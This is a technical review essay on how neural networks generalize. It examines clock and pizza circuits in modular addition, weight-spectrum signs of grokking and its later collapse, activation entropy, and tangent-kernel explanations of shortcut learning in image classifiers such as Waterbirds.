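The additional factor is the length of the averaged vector. If $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the center and the slice is hard to determine. A pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs nearly opposite on one frequency's circle are closer together on another's. Zhong and colleagues studied one such network with $p=59$. It answered only 32.8% of questions correctly when they left it one circle, but 91.4% when they left it three.

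The researchers designed two summary measures to sort many networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the gradient of a logit with respect to the vector for $a$ and the gradient with respect to the vector for $b$. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two vectors, so both gradients are the same and the measure is near 1. *Distance irrelevance* runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the logit of the correct answer depends strongly on $a-b$, as the pizza formula implies. A transformer with attention fixed to be uniform scored 99.37% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while one with ordinary trainable attention scored 33.36% and 0.85. When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from one type to the other fairly abruptly, although all had perfect test accuracy.

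The supposed clock's score of 33% looks odd, because in a pure clock the cosine similarity between the two gradients is $\cos(w_k(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all questions. The result would otherwise be a good example of aggregates detecting a difference in mechanism that doesn't show in behavior.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock and pizza circuits are essentially the same. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and a pizza, grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency, and applied PCA to the inputs of each group. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc. They also prove that the disc appears whenever the neurons give the waves for $a$ and $b$ equal phases. If the phases differ, the points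 form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and in neither case can neurons of this type produce a clock.

They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which input activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer differed by only 0.02 to 0.03. Both differed by at least 0.17 from a network that receives the vectors for $a$ and $b$ side by side, which learns the torus. McCracken and colleagues, an overlapping group, had argued earlier that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. In that algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the sets, much as the Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders.

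Neither of the older measures always distinguishes the two kinds of transformer. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, both mainly reflect how far the phases for $a$ and $b$ differ. "Essentially one" may be a little strong, though. On gradient symmetricity, they found the two kinds of transformer 0.78 apart, not far below the 0.97 between the transformer with trainable attention and a plain network that adds the two vectors. They also found a few neurons in the trainable-attention networks that respond to $a+b$ directly, as in a clock. The difference seems best described as one of degree. The summary measures detected something real, but the circuit analysis behind them had misidentified it, and statistics over whole groups of neurons in hundreds of networks corrected the mistake.

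Lin's transformer has ordinary trainable attention, which was expected to produce clocks, and its kernel supports the correction. A clock would have computed the sum modes before the MLP. But at the MLP's input matrix, the top eigenvectors had an overlap of 3.89 out of 4 with the vector sums and only 0.05 with the sum modes. There could still be a weaker clock component among the lower eigenvectors. The kernel could help with this question because the two circuit analyses had already specified which functions to look for.

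## Long training runs: weight spectra as signs of generalization and its collapse

Unlike a tangent kernel, a weight spectrum can be computed from the weights alone, without data. If the spectrum revealed whether a network had memorized or generalized, anyone who downloads a model could check this without having the training data or running a test. Researchers have tried this approach on networks that grok, because it is easy to see when they generalize, and some have continued training long after that point.

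### What a random matrix looks like

To see what training has done to a layer, we need to know what its spectrum would look like if the weights were random. Suppose a matrix $W$ has $N$ rows and $M$ columns, with $Q=N/M\ge 1$, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. When the matrix is large, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ follow the *Marchenko–Pastur law*:

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2\left(1\pm Q^{-1/2}\right)^2.$$

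Apart from small fluctuations, all eigenvalues lie between the two edges. A layer that connects 784 pixels to 200 units has $Q=3.92$, so with random weights its eigenvalues would fill the band from $0.25\sigma^2$ to $2.27\sigma^2$.

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool by Charles Martin, fits the power law $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ to the tail of eigenvalues that training pulls out of this band. For a tail of $n$ eigenvalues that starts at $\lambda_{\min}$, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate is

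$$\alpha = 1+\frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

The tool tries different starting points for the tail and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data. Starting too far out leaves few eigenvalues to fit and makes $\alpha$ too large. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the share of the tail above it to one eighth when $\alpha=4$, but only to one half when $\alpha=2$. When $\alpha$ is below 2, the power law has no finite average, so a few huge eigenvalues dominate the sum.

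Martin's theory, which borrows from statistical physics, treats a layer with $\alpha$ above about 5 or 6 as barely trained, $\alpha=2$ as ideal, and anything below 2 as overfit.

### Shuffling the weights

WeightWatcher's other check randomly shuffles the entries of the matrix. This destroys every correlation between the weights but keeps their values, so the new spectrum should fit the Marchenko–Pastur law. An eigenvalue that still lies well beyond the law's upper edge is called a *correlation trap*.

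The name is a little misleading, since the shuffle removes the correlations and keeps only the sizes of individual weights. Wherever the shuffle puts an entry of size $a$, the column containing it guarantees an eigenvalue of at least $a^2/N$. In a layer with 200 rows and 200 columns, the upper edge is $4\sigma^2$, so a single weight about 28 times the typical size is enough to make a trap. Prakash and Martin (2026) prove a general version of this condition in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. In practice, traps more often come from several moderately large weights acting together.

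### Networks that lose what they learned

In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network without weight decay on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, or two million passes through the data. The network fitted its training digits within 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy peaked around step one million. Test accuracy then fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin called this late collapse *anti-grokking*.

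Their 2026 work added a one-layer transformer that does addition modulo 113. It also learned to generalize and then partly lost the ability:

| | Before generalizing | At its best | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: average $\alpha$ | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits: traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition: average $\alpha$ | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
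| Addition: traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Both networks kept much of what they had learned, although Prakash and Martin describe test accuracy as collapsing to chance. Accuracy stayed above chance on both tasks, since guessing would give 10% on digits and less than 1% on addition.

The exponent $\alpha$ tracked generalization less well than the theory predicts. When the networks generalized best, its average was close to 2 for addition but not for digits. At the collapse, it fell in one task and rose in the other. In the addition network, the averages before generalization and after the collapse were too close to tell apart. Half of that network's layers had $\alpha$ below 2, a sign of overfitting under the theory, when it generalized best, and none did after the collapse. The 2025 paper presented $\alpha$ as sufficient to identify all three phases, but the 2026 paper calls it a secondary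 signal, after traps.

Traps gave a much cleaner result, appearing in all eight weight matrices of the addition network after the collapse and in none before. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) found the same pattern in an eight-layer language-model architecture that learned made-up facts about 2,000 entities and had to combine pairs of these facts. Adding weight decay to the digit network reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy. All these networks had memorized their training data before they generalized, but had no traps at that stage, so traps are not just a sign of memorization.

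Four rival measures failed to detect the collapse. In the digit network, the overall size of the weights kept growing, as it had during generalization. Activation sparsity, the share of units that are nearly inactive, also kept rising. Weight entropy fell sharply, which earlier work had taken as a sign of generalization. Local circuit complexity, which tracks how much the outputs change after 10% of the weights are set to zero, stayed low throughout. Histograms of individual weights did show the change, as we would expect if traps mainly detect extreme weights. After the collapse, the first layer had a weight of $-14.78$, far outside the earlier range. Prakash and Martin argue that a cutoff on the largest weight would be arbitrary, whereas the random-matrix edge provides one automatically.

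The weight spectra give little advance warning. Traps appeared at about the time test accuracy began to fall, and in the digit network the average $\alpha$ dropped below 2 a little later. The spectra would still help someone who has no test data.

### Do the traps cause the collapse?

After its collapse, the digit network labeled too many digits as 5. When the researchers gave it random noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the digits, it classified almost every sample as 5. Replacing one trap's direction in the first layer with a random vector of matching size made the bias toward 5 much weaker, which is good evidence that the direction affected the network's behavior.

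For most traps, however, removal either lowered test accuracy further, along with training accuracy, or changed very little. Removed traps also tended to come back with more training. Prakash and Martin call a trap harmful if removing it changes test accuracy in either direction, which is odd because a component whose removal makes a network worse would normally count as useful.

To find the important traps without test data, they also propose feeding random inputs to the network before and after removing a trap and measuring how much the output probabilities change. Within one network, this change closely tracked the effect on accuracy. The test shows which traps the network depends on, but not whether removing them would improve the network.

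### From small networks to gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin ran the trap check on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models that OpenAI released in 2025, and found many traps in both. In their earlier paper, they had found unusually many layers with $\alpha$ below 2 in the same models. No behavioral test has confirmed that either model is overfit. Prakash and Martin call the result screening evidence and warn against using trap counts as safety scores, although they suggest that regulators could use traps to gauge a model's safety.

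The small networks provide little basis for interpreting these counts. Each one was compared with itself, and had no traps at its best point and several after the collapse. A downloaded model comes without that earlier state for comparison, and a few extreme weights produce traps regardless of why they are large. The evidence also comes from one pair of researchers, one of whom wrote the tool, so an independent replication would help.

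### The path of the weights

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) instead studied the path that the weights take during training, saving them at regular intervals, subtracting their starting values and applying PCA. The two tasks were SCAN, which involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and Dyck, which involves tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The first principal component explained 70 to 90% of the variance in runs that grokked, but only 15 to 30% in controls that did not.

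This difference looks impressive, but the controls had no weight decay while the grokking runs had a lot of it. Weight decay can produce a dominant component without any learning. At each step it multiplies every weight by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is the decay strength. If nothing else happened, the path would be

$$W_t-W_0=-\left(1-(1-\eta c)^t\right)W_0.$$

This is always a multiple of the starting weights, so one component would explain 100% of the variance. At one of Xu's settings for Dyck, decay alone would remove about 94% of the starting weights by step 2,900, when one of the runs grokked. Xu also compares the paths with random walks with steps of the same length, but the walks have no pull toward zero either.

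It would be better to compare runs that have the same weight decay but different outcomes, and such runs are easy to find. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) varied the training settings of small networks on modular arithmetic, and 297 of the 356 completed runs grokked. Nearly all runs grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did within 150,000 steps at 0.1, and near the boundary the random seed alone could decide the outcome. The evidence would be much stronger if the first component still separated grokking from non-grokking runs with the same weight decay.

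The timing also varies. In a Dyck run, the first component's share peaked at step 600 and then fell well before the network grokked. On SCAN, the share kept rising during and after grokking. Xu also tracked the gap between the two largest singular values in an attention matrix. This gap mostly opened after grokking, and Xu concludes that weight decay caused it by compressing a network that had already generalized.

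Xu therefore prefers a measure of curvature called the *commutator defect*. It compares the weights after a training step on batch $A$ and then batch $B$ with the weights after the same steps in the opposite order:

$$\mathcal D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert},$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches. If the loss has no curvature, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu counts a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

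This happened before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in nearly all of the Dyck runs. In the slowest SCAN run, the warning came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000. This long lead is of limited use, because any signal that always appears early in training has a long lead in every slow run. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the warning came at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

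Whether the defect gives false alarms is also unresolved. Xu reports none on the grounds that no control grokked, but a false alarm would be a control that never grokked but whose defect still rose. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked.

The interventions are hard to interpret. Adding noise that raises the defect made grokking on SCAN happen earlier, at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for three ordinary runs. A single large push prevented it. Both the noise and the push sped up grokking on Dyck, but neither affected it on modular arithmetic. Removing the part of each gradient outside the directions that an ordinary run had used delayed grokking on SCAN and Dyck and prevented it on modular arithmetic. But removing part of the gradient would probably slow most kinds of learning, so this result is only weak evidence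 that the defect itself matters.

### Entropy of the activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, use the spectrum of activations instead of weights. They take the covariance matrix of the last $d$ activations before the output and divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share $p_k$. The *normalized spectral entropy* is

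$$\tilde H=-\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log d}.$$

The entropy equals 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when all the variation is in one direction. In a transformer with $d=128$ that learned addition modulo 97, it fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 by the time the model grokked. This is roughly equivalent to going from 44 equally important directions to 19.

Truong and colleagues' data do not quite support their claim that entropy falls below 0.609 about 1,020 steps before generalization in all ten runs. The threshold is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks must have generalized before reaching it. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different criterion, a drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements. All ten runs met that criterion before they grokked, at step 14,360 on average.

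A run's distance to the threshold can also be used to forecast the time left before grokking. It explained about half of the variation in that time, while the size of the weights explained 7%. The reported error of 4.1% applies just before grokking, when forecasting is easiest. The 95% margin for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way, which is large for runs of this length.

To test whether the fall in entropy causes generalization, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example during training. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps on average. When they also kept the size of the weights the same as in ordinary runs, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 networks still grokked.

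However, mixing does not directly keep entropy high. If the two examples are unrelated, the covariance matrix becomes

$$(0.9^2+0.1^2)\,\Sigma=0.82\,\Sigma,$$

so every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor and the entropy stays the same. Mixing also adds noise to every training example, which could easily slow learning even if entropy played no role. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may have side effects on training, and they stop short of claiming full causal proof.

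The threshold changes with the task. It was between 0.589 and 0.605 for three kinds of modular arithmetic but 0.655 for combining permutations of five objects. On permutations, the early-drop criterion gave a warning in only five of ten runs.

A more troubling case is a false alarm in a plain network without attention, where entropy fell to 0.15 but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains this, but most of Kataria's networks also lacked attention and still grokked. Low entropy shows that a network has concentrated its activations in a few directions, which may be the wrong ones.

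Other summaries of activations have similar exceptions. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) measures loops in the cloud of activations. The measure fell during grokking in ten of twelve runs on modular arithmetic and rose in the other two.

### Which rule the network learned

In modular addition, entropy fell both in the transformers that grokked and in the network that failed, but checking for the Fourier circuit tells them apart. Truong and colleagues measured how well the main directions of the activations matched Fourier waves of the correct answer. The match reached about 0.62 in the transformers that grokked, while a similar measure never exceeded 0.052 in the network that failed.

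Prakash and Martin also did a Fourier analysis of their addition network. The same three frequencies were the strongest in its embedding throughout training. They made up 28% of the embedding's energy when test accuracy was 13%, 89% when accuracy was 100%, and only 12% after accuracy had fallen to 60%. After the collapse, the logits averaged over all questions still favored the right answer, and the same frequencies still dominated them. The network seems to have kept the right rule while its embedding filled up with other frequencies. Filtering those out would test whether they caused the errors.

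Neither a trap count nor $\alpha$ could have revealed this. Shifting the rows of the addition network's output matrix by one place makes the network output $a+b+1$ for every input. The shift reorders the matrix's entries but leaves its singular values the same, so both statistics are unchanged. Training on labels that are all one too high could produce this network, and no weight spectrum would distinguish it from one that adds correctly.

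The Fourier analysis does distinguish them, but only because we know which waves to look for, as with the tangent kernel. Permutations of five objects would already need a different set of functions. Nobody knows which functions to look for in gpt-oss, so we cannot yet compare its trap counts with the rules it has learned.

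## Shortcuts in image classifiers: what the tangent kernel predicts

A weight spectrum contains no information about inputs, so it can't show which rule a network follows. The tangent kernel compares inputs, so it might distinguish a classifier that relies on the animal from one that relies on the background. Researchers have tried this on Waterbirds, a real dataset similar to the lions and huskies example. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which lets researchers directly check how much a network relies on the background.

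### Why large eigenvalues come first

A network with a fixed kernel $K$ learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. This follows from the equation for its training outputs on squared error, $\dot f=-\eta K(f-y)$, where $y$ stands for the labels and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Let $e_i=v_i^\top(y-f)$ be the part of the error along an eigenvector $v_i$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Multiplying both sides by $v_i^\top$ gives

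$$\dot e_i=-\eta\lambda_i e_i,\qquad e_i(t)=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,e_i(0).$$

Removing 90% of this part of the error takes time $2.3/(\eta\lambda_i)$, so the network learns a pattern with twice the eigenvalue twice as fast. This difference in learning speed is called *spectral bias*.

Spectral bias alone does not imply that the finished network relies on a shortcut. If all eigenvalues are positive and training continues long enough, every $e_i$ goes to zero and the network fits all its training photographs, including the birds on the wrong background. To predict what it does with new photographs, we need a second result about the trained network.

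### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two reasons why a network might use a feature. *Predictivity* is how well the feature agrees with the labels, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proposed versions of both that one can compute for real photographs. Represent a feature by a list $g$ with an entry of $+1$ or $-1$ for each of $n$ photographs, such as $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Then

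$$\text{predictivity}=\frac{y^\top g}{n},\qquad \text{availability}=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\left\langle v_i,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right\rangle^2 .$$

A feature that matches 95% of the labels has a predictivity of 0.90 by this formula. Lim and colleagues report match rates, so I use match rates below. Availability is close to 1 if $g$ lies along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue dominates the spectrum, and close to 0 if it lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

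In the two-weight model, with one photograph of each combination of animal and background, classifier B has eigenvalue 36 for the background and 4 for the animal's shape. The corresponding availabilities are 0.99 and 0.11. For classifier A, the values are swapped. On ordinary photographs alone, shape and background have the same value in every photograph, so their availabilities are equal.

### Common groups and rare exceptions

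Lim and colleagues prove their results for linear networks, which have layers but no activation function. In the limit of wide layers, the kernel of such a network is proportional to the inner product of two images, $\langle x,x'\rangle$. They assume that the data form clusters. Cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ in every direction. The average of $xx^\top$ over the data is then

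$$\mathbb E[xx^\top]=\bar\sigma^2 I+\sum_k\pi_k\mu_k\mu_k^\top,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\sum_k\pi_k\sigma_k^2.$$

The kernel's eigenfunctions (eigenvectors for a continuum of inputs) are projections onto the eigenvectors of this matrix, with the same eigenvalues. If the cluster means are perpendicular, each cluster has its own eigenfunction, with eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k=\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

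Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

The other result gives the weight that the trained network puts on each cluster's direction. For squared error, this is the direction's correlation with the label divided by its mean square:

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

The sign depends on the cluster's class. The formula does not require a fixed kernel, because it gives the best linear function regardless of how the network reaches it.

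Suppose each of two classes has a common cluster with $\pi=0.475$, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a rare cluster with $\pi=0.025$, where it does not. All means have length 1 and the average variance is 0.1. The eigenvalues are $0.1+0.475=0.575$ for the common clusters and $0.1+0.025=0.125$ for the rare ones, so the network learns the common clusters 4.6 times faster. The final weights are $0.475/0.575=0.83$ for the common clusters and $0.025/0.125=0.20$ for the rare ones.

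The difference in final weights strongly affects accuracy on new examples. For a new example from a rare cluster, the output averages 0.20 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 0.38 if all clusters have the same variance. The trained network therefore misclassifies about 30% of new examples from the rare clusters, but only 1.5% from the common ones.

This imbalance depends on the variance:

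| Average variance | Eigenvalues, common and rare | Ratio | Final weights, common and rare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.575 and 0.125 | 4.6 | 0.83 and 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.485 and 0.035 | 13.9 | 0.98 and 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.476 and 0.026 | 18.3 | 0.998 and 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.475 and 0.025 | 19 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

As the variance goes to zero, the imbalance in the final weights vanishes, while the imbalance in learning speed grows. The spectrum can therefore have a large gap even when the network ends up treating both groups equally.

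Perpendicular clusters are also a poor model of backgrounds, because they give a landbird on water nothing in common with a waterbird on water. An alternative is to treat shape and background as two separate coordinates of equal size that agree on 95% of photographs, with variance 0.1 around each value. The eigenfunctions are then the sum of shape and background, with eigenvalue 2.0, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.2. The network takes ten times as long to learn to separate shape from background as it does to learn what they have in common, but neither eigenfunction is the shortcut. Lim and colleagues likewise expect slow learning when a shortcut puts clusters from opposite classes close together.

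The formula also implies that limiting the margin between classes does not remove the shortcut. Earlier work mainly blamed shortcuts on the standard cross-entropy loss, which pushes a network to make this margin as wide as possible. One remedy is a penalty on large outputs, which limits the margin. For linear networks with squared error, this penalty shrinks all the weights $w_k$ by the same factor and leaves the decision boundary unchanged. With cross-entropy, a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary as squared error.

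### Patches, birds and blond hair

For networks with activation functions, the connection is empirical. Lim and colleagues first planted a shortcut of known strength. In their Patched-MNIST task, a network must separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a small patch appears in the corner of 95% of the low digits but only 5% of the high ones. They varied the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels and computed the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. The availability of the patch label rose with patch size. This is a useful sanity check but a weak test, because a larger patch contributes more to the inner product of two raw images even before training.

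They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits; the task is to recognize blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. They report that on both datasets a "shortcut label" had higher availability than the true label throughout training. After 1,000 updates, the average difference in availability was 0.015 to 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.016 to 0.026 on CelebA, depending on the loss.

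The best evidence that availability tracks behavior comes from photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on the shortcut label, which had higher availability than the true label early and late in training. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the true label, which now had the higher availability. The cat and dog training photographs were the same in both cases, so availability reflected a difference between the networks, but this is only one pair of conditions.

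Lim and colleagues also used the kernel without a shortcut label. They split the output of a small convolutional network into one part per eigenvector and mapped which pixels each part depended on. The parts with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch in Patched-MNIST, on the background in Waterbirds, and on the background and the edges of the face in CelebA. A person could notice from these maps that the network relies on the background without suspecting it beforehand, which is closer to what we would want from a kernel. But Lim and colleagues show only selected examples and don't report how often the maps point to the shortcut.

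### A label based on the predictions

To define the shortcut label on Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues sorted the test photographs into four groups by bird and background, then gave each group the label that the trained network predicted most often. The network predicted "waterbird" for 93% of waterbirds on water, 47% of waterbirds on land, 24% of landbirds on water and under 1% of landbirds on land. The shortcut label therefore differs from the background only for landbirds on water, and from the true label only for waterbirds on land, where the network's predictions were almost evenly split. It matched about 83% of the test predictions, while the true label matched 82%. On CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%.

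The researchers chose the label to fit behavior they had already observed, so its availability did not predict that behavior. The method also required knowing the background of every test photograph, and anyone who knows the backgrounds can find the problem without a kernel by tabulating accuracy by group.

The measured differences in availability are also fragile. Lim and colleagues computed the kernel on 500 random training photographs. The shortcut and true labels agree on 98.7% of the Waterbirds training data, so they differed on only about six or seven of those photographs, and on four or five in CelebA. For cross-entropy on Waterbirds, the reported uncertainty is three times the difference. This may be a misprint, because the uncertainties for the other losses are much smaller.

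Class imbalance, rather than backgrounds, could explain the result on Waterbirds. With a useless kernel that gives every pair of photographs the same score, a label's availability is the square of the label's average. About 78% of the training photographs show landbirds, so the true label averages $-0.56$ and has an availability of 0.31. The shortcut label puts another 1.3% of photographs on the landbird side, which raises its availability to 0.34. This difference of 0.03 is larger than any that Lim and colleagues measured on this dataset. A better control would relabel the same number of randomly chosen waterbirds as landbirds and compare that label's availability with the shortcut label's. The same objection applies to CelebA, where blond people are a minority, but not to Colored-MNIST, a digit task with balanced classes and color as the shortcut. The difference there was between 0.07 and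 0.10, which is stronger evidence.

Lim and colleagues ran into this problem when they made the birds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The network's test predictions matched the background better than the bird, but the background label had consistently lower availability than the true label. This happened because the network had first learned to classify every photograph as a landbird. That stronger shortcut hid the weaker one, so availability was misleading about the network's reliance on the background. Subtracting averages from the labels and the kernel, as CKA does for activations, might solve this.

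They also warn that eigenvalue and final weight can point in opposite directions when cluster means have different lengths. In the earlier example with variance 0.1, shorten the means of the common clusters from 1 to 0.2. Their eigenvalue drops to 0.119, below the 0.125 of the rare clusters, while their final weight is still four times as large (0.80 against 0.20). I think this is less damaging than it looks. At the center of a cluster, the output has size

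$$|w_k|\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert=1-\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\lambda_k},$$

which always increases with the eigenvalue. For the shortened clusters it is 0.16, against 0.20 for the rare ones. The reversal therefore concerns the weight per unit of input. The order of the eigenvalues still predicts which group the network classifies more reliably, as long as the clusters are perpendicular and equally spread out.

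### Are linear networks biased?

Hermann and colleagues had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about linear networks. They built inputs from two features, a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most as predictive. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core feature. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even when it was less predictive, and this bias increased with depth. Linear networks showed little of this bias.

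Their theorems, which use the tangent kernel of a very wide two-layer network, are consistent with this. Let $a_i$ be the factor that multiplies feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the feature's average distance from the decision boundary, which grows with predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to rescaling either feature, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to rescaling the one with the larger $a_i\mu_i$. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, $\mu$ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's factor is more than 24% larger. The effect is subtle, since the sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative.

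The two accounts are compatible. Hermann and colleagues assume very small variance, and the imbalance that Lim and colleagues found disappears as the variance approaches zero. Hermann and colleagues also measure bias as reliance beyond that of an optimal classifier, whereas Lim and colleagues' linear network is the best linear fit to its data. A network can therefore fail on rare groups without being biased in Hermann's sense.

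Hermann and colleagues also tested availability by changing photographs. They trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on photographs where the bird and background didn't match fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background, or removing the background's color all raised accuracy on those photographs. This is good evidence that availability affects behavior, but it doesn't test whether availability can be measured from a network's kernel.

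### When the same kernel leads to different outcomes

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that a fixed kernel cannot explain how reliance on a shortcut changes during training. In their model, each training example is a player that can push the network toward the core feature or the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under their assumptions, training on the whole dataset at once leads all players to the shortcut, while training on small random batches leads them to the core feature.

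One experiment on Colored-MNIST applied PCA to per-example gradients, which amounts to finding the top eigenvectors of the centered tangent kernel. Before training, the top two principal directions separated digits by color. They still did after full-batch training, but after training with batches of 128 they separated digits by class. The kernel after training showed this difference, but the kernel at initialization could not have predicted it because the outcome depended on batch size.

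However, the difference in behavior was small. Test accuracy was 97.1% with full batches and 98.1% with small ones. Color matched the label 90% of the time, so the networks classified at least 71% and 81% of the digits with misleading colors correctly, even if all their errors were on those digits. Both networks therefore relied mostly on the digit rather than the color. The theory also assumes that the network contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

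Li and colleagues explain color's initial advantage by the variance in the raw pixels, which can be measured without a network. Color accounts for 25.4% of this variance and digit class for 16.6%. This fits the result for linear networks, whose top eigenfunctions depend only on the images. Any claim that a tangent kernel predicts a shortcut should be compared with this baseline.

### How well the kernel stands in for the network

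A correct reading of the kernel is useful only if the kernel resembles the network. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) tested this by relabeling photographs according to the sign of each eigenvector of the kernel at initialization, then training networks on each new labeling task. Both the networks and *linearized* models, which replace a network with its first-order approximation, were less accurate on tasks with smaller eigenvalues, so the kernel ranked the tasks by difficulty.

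The tangent kernel did not predict the accuracies. On the task from the 400th eigenvector, ResNet-18 reached 64.7%, while its linearization at initialization reached 92.8%. A linear model using the kernel from the end of training reached only 57.8%. During training the kernel had rotated toward the training labels, which made them faster to fit but in this case hurt generalization. A trained kernel's alignment with a label therefore partly reflects what the network had to fit, and is not evidence that the network learned a rule that generalizes.

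In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on a normalized version of a trained network's tangent kernel. They then checked whether the classifier ranked test inputs by confidence in the same order as the network. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88 over eight combinations of network and dataset. For ResNet-18 it was 0.78, so the classifier and the network agreed on the order of about 89% of pairs of inputs. A kernel built from activations in several layers did almost as well on ResNet-18, at 0.77, but the tangent kernel was clearly better on a language model, at 0.81 against 0.65.

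The kernel matched the network less closely when the network had a planted shortcut. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and gave all of these the same label. The correlation was 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on images with the square. The researchers could still use the kernel to detect the square. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square, which caught every image with a square and raised almost no false alarms. This required knowing which training images had squares, so it shows that the kernel contains the information but not that someone could discover the shortcut this way. Computing the full kernel for ResNet-18 took 389 hours. Random projections of the gradients reduced the time to 1.1 hours and the correlation to 0.74.

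Newer work mostly clarifies when the approximation holds. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) reports that the gap between a trained network and its linearized model shrinks as the layers grow wider. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (Liu, Tai et al., 2025) found that adding a layer affected the errors of networks and their corresponding kernels differently. It also found that a kernel that ignores training made nearly the same errors as the tangent kernel. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) reports that the linear approximation often fails for networks of ordinary width but largely holds when a pretrained model is fine-tuned, because its weights move little.

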